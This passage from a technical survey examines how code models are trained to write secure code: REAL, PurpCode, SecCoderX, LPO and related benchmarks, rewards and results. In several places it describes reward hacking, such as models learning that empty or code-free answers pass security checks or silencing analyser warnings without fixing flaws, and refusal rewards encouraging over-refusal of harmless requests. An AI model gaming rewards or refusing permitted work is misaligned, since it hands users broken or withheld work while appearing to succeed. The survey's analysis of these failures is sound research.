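| Uses `fgets` but does not compile | Not run | Not run | −1 |

The program that does nothing no longer receives the maximum reward, but it still scores as well as the working program that uses `gets`. The loop can overflow just as `gets` can, yet it receives the same reward as the secure program.

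REAL's detector mostly traces the flow of data. For SQL injection, in which user input changes the meaning of a database query, it checks whether input can reach the database without passing through a safeguard. It covers 18 CWE entries, including several kinds of injection, weak cryptography and missing authorisation, but no buffer errors. Yao and colleagues designed it to catch as many flaws as possible, which also produces more false alarms.

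REAL trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes. One of its benchmarks, SecCodePLT+, adds the detector to Python tasks from *SECODEPLT*, with 655 tasks for training and 164 for testing. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent.

| Training | Passes functional tests | Passes the detector | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 39 | 11 |
| Fine-tuning on secure solutions | 87 | 51 | 46 |
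| Reinforcement learning, tests only | 78 | 35 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, detector only | 34 | 84 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, both (REAL) | 76 | 83 | 62 |

A model trained with both scores in the reward did nearly as well on each measure as a model trained on that measure alone, and twice as many of its programs passed both. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning did better than REAL (46% against 40%).

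A second benchmark, SafeSQL, consists of database tasks. Rewarding the 7-billion-parameter model only for passing tests raised its functional pass rate from 65% to 87% but reduced the share of its programs that passed the detector from 88% to 6%. Such a reward can evidently make a model's code much less secure. With the combined reward, 86% of the programs worked and all of them passed the detector.

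These security figures come from the same detector that supplied the reward, which gives REAL an advantage over the fine-tuned model. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained models with REAL's security reward on the same tasks but graded them with the benchmark's own functional and security tests. The joint pass rate was 57% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 39% for the 3-billion-parameter one, compared with the 62% and 60% that Yao and colleagues reported using their detector. The two groups also used different training algorithms, so the change of grader may not explain all of the smaller model's drop.

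When Le and colleagues trained the smaller model, the reward kept rising while the joint pass rate on unseen tasks eventually fell. The model may have learned to satisfy the detector without writing safer code. It may also have overfitted to the 655 training tasks. With the same tasks and settings, a reward based on attacking the running program reached 49%. This suggests that the detector was at least part of the problem, although the better result came from Le and colleagues' own method.

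### PurpCode: learning written rules

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training a model both to write secure code and to refuse to help attackers. A team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed the method for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a university competition, and presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They trained their main model, PurpCode-32B, from the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

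The first stage, rule learning, teaches the model to reason about security rules before it answers:

1. The model receives a request along with general safety guidelines and the coding rules that the request is likely to lead it to break. Each rule comes with an explanation and examples.
2. It writes eight answers, each starting with an analysis of the request and the relevant rules.
3. Automated checks reject the bad answers. If any pass, one goes into the training data.
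4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the request and the chosen answer, with only a short reminder of the general guidelines.

Because the training examples leave out the detailed rules, the model has to learn to recall them. For example, if a request involves loading a YAML configuration file, the model should mention CWE-20 (improper input validation) in its analysis and use `yaml.safe_load` instead of `yaml.load`. Models often got this choice wrong in CWEval.

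Liu and colleagues skipped this stage in a preliminary experiment and found reinforcement learning ineffective, because the original model's security reasoning was not good enough for the reward to reinforce.

### Rewards for code and for refusals

The second stage uses reinforcement learning on about 143,000 prompts, with different checks for different kinds of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Check |
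|---|---|---|
| Coding requests likely to produce insecure code | 78,000 | CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 8,000 | A language model judges whether the answer helps an attacker |
| Ordinary coding problems | 46,000 | Tests run the code |
| Basic security questions | 11,000 | A language model judges whether the answer is appropriate or a needless refusal |

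An answer normally gets a reward of 1 if it passes every check and 0 if it fails any. But Liu and colleagues had much the same problem as Yao and colleagues, because the model learned that an answer without code always counts as secure. They changed the reward for secure-coding prompts to 1 for code that passes CodeGuru, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for insecure code. They still reward refusals because some coding requests are malicious and because they consider a refusal better than vulnerable code.

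That 0.8 can still encourage refusals. PurpCode uses an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes one secure program, one refusal and two insecure programs. Their rewards are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, which average 0.45 with a standard deviation of about 0.46. The refusal's advantage is therefore about 0.8, and training makes it more likely even if the request was harmless. The incentive for over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, is strongest on prompts for which the model seldom writes secure code. The 11,000 security questions counteract this incentive.

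Unlike REAL, which runs functional tests and the detector on the same program, PurpCode tests function on ordinary coding problems and scans for flaws on secure-coding prompts. A program written for a secure-coding prompt gets full marks if CodeGuru finds nothing, even if the program does not do what the prompt asked.

CodeGuru has 131 documented detectors for Python. Liu and colleagues built their prompts from vulnerable code in which about half of CodeGuru's findings were unclosed resources, operating-system command injection and use of discouraged library functions. None of the ten most common types of finding was a buffer error. The team also had a language model translate vulnerable code from other languages, such as C and C++, into Python. CodeGuru confirmed a flaw in only 3% of the 58,000 resulting snippets, probably in part because many C flaws are memory errors, which ordinary Python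 code cannot reproduce.

### What each stage changed

The table shows PurpCode-32B's results at each stage, in percent. CodeLMSec is another set of prompts designed to elicit insecure code. XSCode has 589 harmless coding requests that contain security-related words. An answer counts only if the model does not refuse and CodeGuru finds nothing. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are general coding benchmarks with more thorough tests than the originals.

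| Measure | Before training | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval instruct prompts, no CodeGuru findings | 64.8 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| CodeLMSec, no CodeQL findings | 29.2 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| CWEval, Python tasks, joint pass rate | 40.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| CyberSecEval harmless requests answered | 84.4 | 62.5 | 92.7 |
| XSCode, answered without findings | 86.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 |
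| *HumanEval+* | 83.5 | 81.1 | 83.5 |
| MBPP+ | 75.1 | 74.9 | 74.1 |

Rule learning made the model refuse more, including harmless requests that can look like requests for help with an attack. The share of these it answered in CyberSecEval fell by 22 percentage points. Reinforcement learning raised that share above its original level and improved the security scores, while general coding ability barely changed.

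CodeLMSec is a partly independent check because it uses CodeQL, whereas the reward came from CodeGuru. Unlike CodeLMSec, CWEval also tests whether the code works. It has only 25 Python tasks, so the rise from 40% to 48% means the model solved 12 tasks securely instead of 10, a much smaller gain than the 66 points on CodeLMSec. The Amazon version of the paper also reports CWEval scores for five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. All five scored higher than PurpCode-32B, between 52% and 84%, although PurpCode-32B beat them on both scan-based benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute PurpCode-32B's lower CWEval score to its weaker general coding ability.

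They also compared training methods on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Measure (%) | Before training | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec, no CodeQL findings | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 98.4 |
| CWEval, Python tasks, joint pass rate | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| CyberSecEval harmless requests answered | 90.1 | 26.3 | 94.3 | 97.9 |
| *HumanEval+* | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |

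The SafeCoder model scored almost as well as the PurpCode model on CodeLMSec, but it answered only about a quarter of the harmless requests and solved 5 of the CWEval tasks securely, down from 12. Liu and colleagues conclude that its security depends largely on over-refusal. Their measure may overstate refusals, because it counts any answer that the judge does not consider appropriate, even an irrelevant one, as a refusal. The drop on *HumanEval+* suggests that training also damaged the model's ability to write code. ProSec and PurpCode are one task apart on CWEval, which is too small a difference to rank them.

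For the Amazon competition, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model supplied by the organisers. University teams tried to draw unsafe answers from it in conversations of up to five exchanges. On about 1,000 conversations from the third tournament, the model resisted in 32.8% before training, 66.7% after rule learning and 81.3% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore cut the failure rate from 33.3% to 18.7%.

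These figures combine two kinds of failure, insecure Python code and help with cyberattacks, and do not measure whether the code worked. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, also generated the reasoning examples for this model's rule learning, so the doubling partly reflects a stronger teacher model. Over the two stages, the score fell from 57.6% to 54.1% on one of the organisers' two coding tests and rose from 92.7% to 93.0% on the other.

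### When the analyser has nothing to report

An analyser can guide training only if its findings differ between programs. If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, every GRPO advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. PurpCode uses prompts designed to elicit flaws and adjusts how many it draws for each batch. If it needs 64 prompts with differing rewards and only half the prompts in the previous batch had them, it draws 128 for the next.

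*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) used ordinary programming-contest problems instead. Its reward weights functional correctness at 0.6 and the results of the Python analyser Bandit at 0.4. Because the models rarely passed a test, the reward included partial credit for code that had valid syntax, ran without an error or printed something.

Sijwali and Saha evaluated four versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 prompts each. Bandit reported no issues in any of the 80 programs, so the security score was always 1. This added the same 0.4 to every reward and did not favour any program over another. They acknowledge that the score did not distinguish the models. If findings were just as rare during training, the model learned nothing from the security part of the reward.

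A clean scan was also weak evidence of security here, because Bandit can only check valid Python, and only 15% to 60% of each version's programs were valid. Only one of the 80 programs passed any test. Sijwali and Saha's larger comparison of existing models shows a similar pattern. DeepSeek-6.7B solved 14.3% of the problems, and 96.3% of its programs had no findings, while StarCoder2-7B solved 1.3%, and 99.7% of its programs had no findings.

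Many C analysers need code that compiles, so a reward that treats "no findings" as secure could likewise teach a model to write broken code. REAL's penalty of −1 removes this incentive.

Missed flaws are harder to deal with. Le and colleagues ran CodeQL on CWEval programs from three recent models, and it flagged only 34% of the insecure programs and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones. Used as a reward, it would have given most of the vulnerable code full marks for security and penalised some secure code. Le and colleagues warn that such a reward can also favour rewrites that silence a warning without fixing the flaw.

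CodeQL's findings still helped somewhat. When GPT-5.4 mini revised its CWEval programs over five rounds with CodeQL's feedback, its joint pass rate rose by 6.7 points. Feedback from attacks on the running program raised it by 25.2 points.

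## SecCoderX: a learned reward model for vulnerabilities

SecCoderX, released in February 2026, replaces the static analyser with a language model trained to recognise vulnerabilities. Its developers, Wu and colleagues, had three reasons for not using an analyser as the reward. An analyser covers only certain weaknesses and languages. Thorough analysers such as CodeQL are too slow to scan thousands of programs at every training step. Many also require C and C++ code to compile, which an isolated function often doesn't. A language model can judge any fragment, although its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule.

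Unlike REAL and PurpCode, SecCoderX trains code models on C and C++ (along with Java, JavaScript and Python), so its reward can penalise a buffer overflow.

### Prompts from known vulnerabilities

Researchers who study vulnerability detection have built large collections of vulnerable functions from security fixes. One collection, PrimeVul, contains 6,968 vulnerable C and C++ functions. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) labels a function as vulnerable if it was the only function a security fix changed, or if the public record of the vulnerability points to it.

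These collections contain the flawed code but no request that might have led someone to write it. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to supply the requests:

1. Gemini reads a vulnerable function and invents five or ten realistic projects in which a programmer might write something similar.
2. A script assigns one of the five programming languages to each project at random.
3. Gemini writes a coding request that suits the project and is likely to lead to the same weakness. The request must not ask for unsafe code or hint at the weakness.

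This produced about 24,000 prompts covering 24 CWE entries. In one case, Gemini started with a C function that reads a default folder from a server's settings. The function contained CWE-59, a flaw in which a program follows a link to a file it should not touch. Gemini turned it into requests for a build tool in Python, a deployment tool in Java and a music program in JavaScript. The Python request requires the tool to reject any path outside the workspace, which is close to the kind of hint that the instructions forbid, though it doesn't mention links.

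If a weakness cannot occur in the assigned language, Gemini can switch to another, so a buffer-overflow prompt assigned to Python should end up in C or C++. The paper does not report how many of the 24,000 prompts concern memory errors.

### Training the reward model

The reward model started as Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model. In the first stage, GPT-4.1 wrote explanations for labelled functions, covering what the code does, which weaknesses it might contain and whether each is present. Fine-tuning on 37,000 of these examples taught the smaller model to reason the same way before giving a verdict of "Vulnerable" or "Not Vulnerable". The second stage trained the model with GRPO on another dataset, R2Vul, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict.

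When the reward model scores a program, it also receives the CWE entry for the vulnerability that the prompt was designed to elicit. For a prompt aimed at CWE-787, it can check for out-of-bounds writes. Without this information, its average precision fell from 59% to 54% and its recall from 81% to 79%.

The trained model can reach a correct verdict with a false explanation. Wu and colleagues show a C++ function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow that contains an out-of-bounds write. The original Qwen3-8B missed the flaw after a long, repetitive analysis. The trained model classified the function as vulnerable, but its explanation was that the function writes to a list before checking whether the batch number is too large. The code actually makes that check before the write. The lack of a check for negative batch numbers seems a likelier cause, but the explanation omits it.

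The training examples may have encouraged such mistakes. GPT-4.1's instructions included the correct verdict along with a request not to use it, so GPT-4.1 could have written explanations to fit an answer it already had.

Another learned reward, *SecCodePRM* (2026), scores each step of a program as it is written, which could help locate where a flaw first appears. Its training labels come from human annotators or from static analysers such as CodeQL, so it may miss the same flaws the analysers do.

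### How noisy the reward is

Across four test sets, the reward model averages 59.37% precision and 81.20% recall. It flags about four in five vulnerable programs, but about four in ten of the programs it flags are secure, and these lose the security reward.

The individual results behind the averages differ widely. In the table, the shares of safe code flagged are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that half of each test set is vulnerable. This assumption fits the published figures closely. The last two columns show the share of vulnerable code flagged minus the share of safe code flagged, in percentage points.

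| Test set | Vulnerable code flagged | Safe code flagged | Difference | Difference after the first stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul (C and C++) | 81% | 80% | 1 | 8 |
| SVEN | 84% | 61% | 23 | 33 |
| ProSec | 89% | 68% | 21 | 32 |
| R2Vul | 71% | 27% | 44 | 31 |

On PrimeVul, the only dataset limited to C and C++, the reward model flagged safe functions almost as often as vulnerable ones. The second training stage made the model better at telling the two apart on R2Vul, the dataset used in that stage, but worse on the other three.

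Wu and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion because they compare F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The second stage raised the average F1 from 62.61% to 67.90%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.34%. But on a balanced test set, a detector that flags everything has 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 67%. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested seven large models on six sets of vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. Models that flagged both versions more often had higher F1 scores, while how often a model judged both versions correctly was nearly unrelated to its F1.

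The task is also hard for much larger models. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, and on average they flagged vulnerable functions only 4 to 11 percentage points more often than fixed ones. A fix may change only a buffer size or add a single check. Some functions are also vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, and a detector cannot determine this from the function alone. Programs that a code model writes from scratch are more self-contained, so the reward model may classify them more accurately than the functions in PrimeVul.

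GRPO can learn from a noisy reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed rewards that are either right or wrong and found that the outcome depends on one quantity:

J = share of good answers rewarded − share of bad answers rewarded

If J is positive, good answers become more common, though more slowly when J is small. If J is zero, nothing improves, and if J is negative, bad answers displace good ones. Experiments on Python tasks with artificial errors showed the same pattern.

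For the security verdict, J is the "difference" in the table above. Averaged over the four sets, the reward model classifies 41% of safe programs and 19% of vulnerable ones as safe, so J is about 0.22. Secure code would receive the security reward roughly twice as often as insecure code, which is enough for a model to learn from. If J for C code is closer to PrimeVul's 0.01, a model would learn almost nothing about memory safety from the verdict.

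The share of alarms that are false also grows as the code model improves. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are vulnerable. At the same average rates, the reward model flags 16 of them and 47 of the 80 safe ones, so about three in four alarms are false.

The analysis by Rad and colleagues assumes that errors do not depend on anything the code model can control. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can ruin it. In one experiment they describe, a language model judged whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model being trained had learned to give empty answers that the judge accepted. SecCoderX has to prevent the code model from exploiting its reward model in the same way.

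### The reward formula

Functional tests would catch empty programs, but Wu and colleagues considered good tests too expensive to write for so many varied prompts. They also decided against using language models to judge whether code works during training, because commercial models cost too much and open ones were unreliable. Instead, they compared each new answer with a reference, the code model's answer to the same prompt before security training. They reasoned that a security fix usually adds a check or changes a few lines, so a secure answer that resembles the reference probably still does the same job.

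reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the answer is marked as a code block, otherwise 0 |
| Security | 2 if the reward model finds no vulnerability, otherwise 0 |
| Length | 1 if the answer is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the reference, measured in lines; −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter; −2 otherwise |
| Similarity | From 0 to 1, the share of the reference's structure that also appears in the answer |

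A parser turns each program into a tree of statements and expressions, and the similarity measure compares the trees. It ignores names, so renaming a variable does not affect the result.

Here are three correctly formatted answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Format | Security | Length | Security × length × (1 + similarity) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, normal length, similarity 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 3.6 | 7.6 |
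| Insecure, same length and similarity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 × 1 × 1.8 = 0 | 2 |
| Empty but "secure", similarity 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 × (−2) × 1 = −4 | −3 |

If these were the only answers, their GRPO advantages would be about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. Training would make the secure program more likely, the empty one less likely, and the insecure one roughly as likely as before. In practice, the code model writes ten answers per prompt.

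The length limit can also penalize a proper repair. Including the header and `main` function, the greeting program takes 7 lines with `gets` and 11 with `fgets`, which is 57% more. If the `gets` version is the reference, the `fgets` version gets −2 for length. With a similarity of 0.8, its total reward is 1 + 2 − 2 − 7.2 = −6.2, which is worse than the empty answer's −3. Because the product is negative, greater similarity makes the penalty larger. Repeating the `gets` program gets a reward of 2 if the reward model flags it. This is mainly a problem for short programs, since a 100-line reference allows 50 more lines. Wu and colleagues drop prompts whose reference has fewer than five lines, but that would not exclude this one.

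### A C function before and after training

In one CyberSecEval prompt, the task is to write a C function that takes a string and a size limit. The function should return a copy of the string with a slash added at the end, or a null pointer if the string exceeds the limit.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote code that measured the string, reserved enough memory for the text, the slash and the terminator, and filled it with `strcpy` and `strcat`. After training, its code measured the string once, stored the length, used `strncpy` to copy exactly that many characters, and added the slash and terminator explicitly.

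Wu and colleagues say the first version is vulnerable to a buffer overflow because another part of the program could lengthen the string after the function has measured it. The second version is safer in that case. But if the string stays the same, the first version never overflows, because it reserves exactly the right amount of memory. A rule that matches `strcpy` by name would still count the change as removing a flaw.

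Both versions also return a null pointer when the string's length equals the limit. The prompt specifies this only when the length exceeds the limit, so both are probably wrong, unless the limit is meant to include the terminator. A reward for resembling the original answer can preserve its mistakes as well as its function.

### The Effective Safety Rate

To measure security and function together, Wu and colleagues use the Effective Safety Rate (ESR):

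ESR = average over prompts of function score × security result

The security result is 1 if the benchmark finds the program secure and 0 if not. The function score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit, which the joint pass rate does not. A hypothetical set of four programs shows the difference:

| Program | Function score | Security result | Contribution to ESR | Counts towards joint pass rate |
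|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Passes half the functional tests and is secure | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Works but is insecure | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Prints nothing and is secure | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The ESR is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 37.5%, while the joint pass rate is 25%. An ESR is therefore usually higher than a joint pass rate for the same programs, and the two are not directly comparable.

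On CWEval, the function score is the share of functional tests that a program passes. CyberSecEval has no such tests, so Wu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score each program from 0 to 5, given its prompt, and divided the score by 5.

The SecCoderX paper trains three code models and compares the results with those of ProSec, which uses preference pairs, and SafeCoder, which fine-tunes on repaired code. The table shows averages of the CyberSecEval and CWEval results, in percent.

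| Model | Training | Security rate | Function score | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | None | 43.99 | 39.39 | 19.96 |
| | ProSec | 46.48 | 20.65 | 11.60 |
| | SafeCoder | 50.04 | 30.88 | 17.15 |
| | SecCoderX | 48.97 | 41.76 | 21.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 47.58 | 52.36 | 28.44 |
| | ProSec | 43.11 | 23.54 | 13.08 |
| | SafeCoder | 44.44 | 37.66 | 19.49 |
| | SecCoderX | 55.36 | 50.99 | 31.91 |
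| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 47.57 | 57.25 | 32.45 |
| | ProSec | 48.30 | 37.15 | 20.53 |
| | SafeCoder | 43.71 | 40.35 | 20.15 |
| | SecCoderX | 54.03 | 56.31 | 35.82 |

SecCoderX has the highest ESR for all three models, and its function scores stay within about 2.4 points of the originals. *SoK*, a survey by Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), lists lost function as a general drawback of training models for security, so function scores this close to the originals are unusual.

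The paper's headline improvement of about 10% in ESR is relative. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ESR rose from 32.45% to 35.82%, a gain of 3.4 percentage points. It rose by 2.0 points for CodeLlama-7B and 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The reported losses of 14% to 54% with ProSec and SafeCoder are also relative.

The two benchmarks also give different pictures of SecCoderX:

| Model | ESR on CyberSecEval, before → after | ESR on CWEval, before → after |
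|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.96 → 25.81 | 18.96 → 18.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 26.49 → 29.50 | 30.39 → 34.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 31.98 → 37.32 | 32.91 → 34.31 |

On CWEval, which uses tests to measure function, CodeLlama-7B's rate fell slightly and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rose by only 1.4 points. CWEval has 119 tasks, so one task can change the rate by 0.8 points. Much of the average improvement for these two models therefore depends on Gemini's scores.

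Wu and colleagues checked 50 of those scores by hand and agreed with the vast majority, but they give no exact figure. Gemini may also be a lenient judge of its own code. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was itself evaluated, it gave its CyberSecEval programs an average function score of 95%, but its programs scored only 35% on CWEval, which runs tests on them. GPT-4.1's scores were 88% and 74%. Gemini's low CWEval score could have another cause, such as answers that ran out of tokens. But the two methods also gave opposite results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose function score after SecCoderX training rose from 54% to 57% according to Gemini and fell from 60% to 56% on CWEval.

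The security results are more convincing because neither benchmark grades programs with SecCoderX's reward model. CyberSecEval's detector found no vulnerabilities in 69% to 74% of the trained models' programs, compared with 62% to 64% before training. On CWEval, the number of secure programs rose from 39 to 50 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and from 40 to 46 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but only from 28 to 29 for CodeLlama-7B. The paper does not separate the results by language, so the improvement in C is unknown.

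Using a larger model without security training raised average ESR more than SecCoderX did. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B without security training had an average ESR of 41.83%, six points above the 7-billion-parameter model trained with SecCoderX. The larger model's security rate was about a point lower, but its programs worked much more often.

### Removing one part of the reward at a time

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B again with each part of the reward left out in turn. These are averages over both benchmarks, in percent.

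| Reward | Security rate | Function score | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.57 | 57.25 | 32.45 |
| Full reward | 54.03 | 56.31 | 35.82 |
| Without security | 48.08 | 59.69 | 33.21 |
| Without length | 48.30 | 57.13 | 33.52 |
| Without similarity | 56.00 | 50.76 | 36.36 |
| Without format | 55.42 | 54.64 | 36.43 |

Leaving out the reward model's verdict removed most of the security gain, so the code model evidently learned from the verdict despite its noise. The effect is clearest on CyberSecEval, where the security rate was 69.40% with the verdict and 60.04% without it. On CWEval, the model wrote 40 secure programs before any training, 43 after training without the verdict, and 46 after training with it.

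The length term mattered almost as much. Without it, the security rate fell by nearly six points. Wu and colleagues suggest that the term keeps the model trying small repairs to its original answer instead of entirely different programs.

Dropping the similarity term lowered the function score by 5.55 points but slightly raised the ESR, from 35.82% to 36.36%. An insecure program adds nothing to ESR however well it works, so losing function in insecure programs doesn't reduce it. The effect again differed by benchmark, with ESR rising from 34.31% to 37.03% on CWEval but falling from 37.32% to 35.68% on CyberSecEval. The overall difference is too small to show that the term does harm, but the ablation doesn't support including it if the aim is a high ESR. A developer who cares about function in every program, including insecure ones, would have more reason to keep it.

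### Why ProSec looked harmless in its own tests

Xu and colleagues reported that ProSec slightly improved general coding, whereas Wu and colleagues found that it roughly halved CodeLlama-7B's average function score. Both can be right, because Xu and colleagues used ordinary programming problems, while Wu and colleagues tested function on the security prompts themselves, where ProSec had changed the model's behaviour most.

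The table shows both kinds of measurement for CodeLlama-7B, in percent. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved on the first attempt, and pass@10 is the share solved in at least one of ten attempts.

| Measure | Before | ProSec | SafeCoder | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HumanEval+*, pass@1 | 25.98 | 25.98 | 34.88 | 28.29 |
| *HumanEval+*, pass@10 | 57.32 | 34.76 | 68.90 | 59.15 |
| MBPP+, pass@1 | 37.57 | 38.73 | 47.41 | 42.12 |
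| MBPP+, pass@10 | 67.20 | 47.88 | 70.37 | 62.70 |
| Function score on CyberSecEval | 36.29 | 13.91 | 25.85 | 38.64 |
| Function score on CWEval | 42.49 | 27.39 | 35.91 | 44.87 |

ProSec did not reduce first-attempt performance on ordinary problems, as Xu and colleagues also found. On the security prompts, however, the function score fell by more than half on CyberSecEval and by about a third on CWEval. ProSec's training method may explain these drops, because it favours untested repairs on security prompts.

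First-attempt scores do not capture the fall in pass@10. Suppose one model has an even chance of solving each problem in half of a test set and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@10 is about 50%. A second model always solves the same quarter of the problems and no others, so both scores are 25%. ProSec moved CodeLlama-7B towards the second pattern. The model solved as many *HumanEval+* problems per attempt as before, but it solved far fewer different problems over ten attempts.

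ProSec also raised CodeLlama-7B's security rate on CyberSecEval from 64% to 77% but lowered it on CWEval from 24% to 16%. Code that does not run can pass a scan but not CWEval's tests, which may be one reason for the difference.

SafeCoder improved CodeLlama-7B on ordinary problems but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's pass@1 on *HumanEval+* from 79.88% to 62.07%. The ordinary coding examples in SafeCoder's training data may have helped CodeLlama, an older model, but taught Qwen, a stronger one, to write worse code. On the security prompts, functional correctness fell for all three models.

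The comparison is not entirely fair to ProSec. No ProSec version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was available, so Wu and colleagues trained one on pairs made from CodeLlama-7B's mistakes rather than Qwen's own. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen result is therefore weak evidence about the method as designed. In their own comparison, Liu and colleagues found that ProSec slightly improved a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's results on CWEval's Python tasks, so it may not worsen every model's results on security prompts.

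## LPO and SRCode: training on the few tokens that decide security

A secure function and a vulnerable one may differ by a single call or check. In SVEN's array example, the secure program adds only `&& i >= 0`, about five tokens. If the function has 100 tokens, about 95 of the 100 terms in an ordinary fine-tuning loss come from code unrelated to the flaw. GRPO gives every token in a program the same advantage, so a low reward for a missing check also makes a correct loop or print statement less likely.

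*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (ACL, July 2025) introduced Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), which concentrates training on the tokens that differ between a secure and a vulnerable program. SRCode (February 2026) rewards the tokens that a larger model labels as protective. SVEN and SafeCoder had limited their security losses to changed code before LPO applied the idea to preference pairs and SRCode applied it to reinforcement learning. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* nonetheless presents LPO as the latest step towards precision, after fine-tuning and DPO.

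### DiSCo: 10,000 pairs from GPT-4o

Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues developed LPO and used it to train models on DiSCo, their own dataset of paired insecure and secure Python programs. They collected 534 descriptions of security issues from MITRE's website and the documentation of CodeQL and Bandit, and listed 75 Python libraries that programmers often use insecurely. In each prompt, they gave GPT-4o one issue and one library and asked for a vulnerable program, a version fixed with minimal changes, explanations of why the first was insecure and the second secure, and a short request that didn't mention the flaw and could lead to either program.

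CodeQL and Bandit found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. GPT-4o then revised its code using the analysers' findings, which lowered that share to 12.7%. Three rounds of revision lowered it to 9.4%, but the code became over-engineered, and a model trained on it did slightly worse on both security and general coding. Hasan and colleagues therefore used only one round. The final dataset has 9,987 pairs, covers 431 CWE entries and cost about $100 to generate.

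One published pair answers a request for a function that fetches a web page. The vulnerable version selects an outdated encryption protocol and turns off certificate checks. The secure version corrects both flaws but also adds a time limit and error handling, so some of the differences are unrelated to the flaws. The vulnerable version would also fail when run, because it passes the `requests` library an argument it does not accept. The procedure misses such errors because it scans programs without running them.

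On average, 26.1% of the tokens in a secure program and 15.6% of those in a vulnerable one are unique to that version. SafeCoder's pairs differed less, in about 9% of the code.

### The LPO loss

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to explain a possible flaw and then write the secure program. LPO follows. A text-comparison tool marks the tokens that appear in only one of the two programs, and training tries to reduce this loss:

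Δ = (β ÷ |s|) × Σ log P(marked secure token) − (β ÷ |v|) × Σ log P(marked vulnerable token)

loss = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α × Σ log P(unmarked secure token)

Here |s| and |v| are the lengths of the secure and vulnerable programs in tokens. The function σ, the scale β and the margin γ work as in SimPO, the preference method that ProSec uses. The final term is the ordinary next-token loss on the rest of the secure answer, including the explanation. Hasan and colleagues set β to 10, γ to 5.4 and α to 0.05.

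The table applies the first part of the loss to two hypothetical pairs. In the first pair, the secure program replaces `strcpy` with `snprintf`, and both programs have 40 tokens. In the second, the secure program has 40 tokens and differs from the insecure one only by an added bounds check.

| Pair | Total log-probability, marked secure tokens | Total log-probability, marked vulnerable tokens | Δ | First part of loss |
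|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call replaced, before training | −8 | −2 | −1.5 | 6.90 |
| Call replaced, after training | −2 | −26 | 6.0 | 0.44 |
| Check added, before training | −8 | None marked | −2.0 | 7.40 |
| Check added, after training | −0.4 | None marked | −0.1 | 5.50 |

Many repairs of memory errors in C only add code. For these repairs, the vulnerable program has no tokens that the repaired program lacks, so training has none to make less likely. The first part of the loss then cannot fall below about 5.4, and training on such a pair amounts to fine-tuning on the added check.

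The final term of the loss keeps the model writing usable code. Without it, models learned to produce code that was incoherent or did not parse, which an analyser can wrongly classify as secure. The table shows the effect of changing one part of StarCoder2-7B's training at a time. Hasan and colleagues measured security on the SecurityEval prompts and general coding on the Python problems in HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of *HumanEval*.

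| Training | Programs with findings (%) | Problems solved on the first attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.2 |
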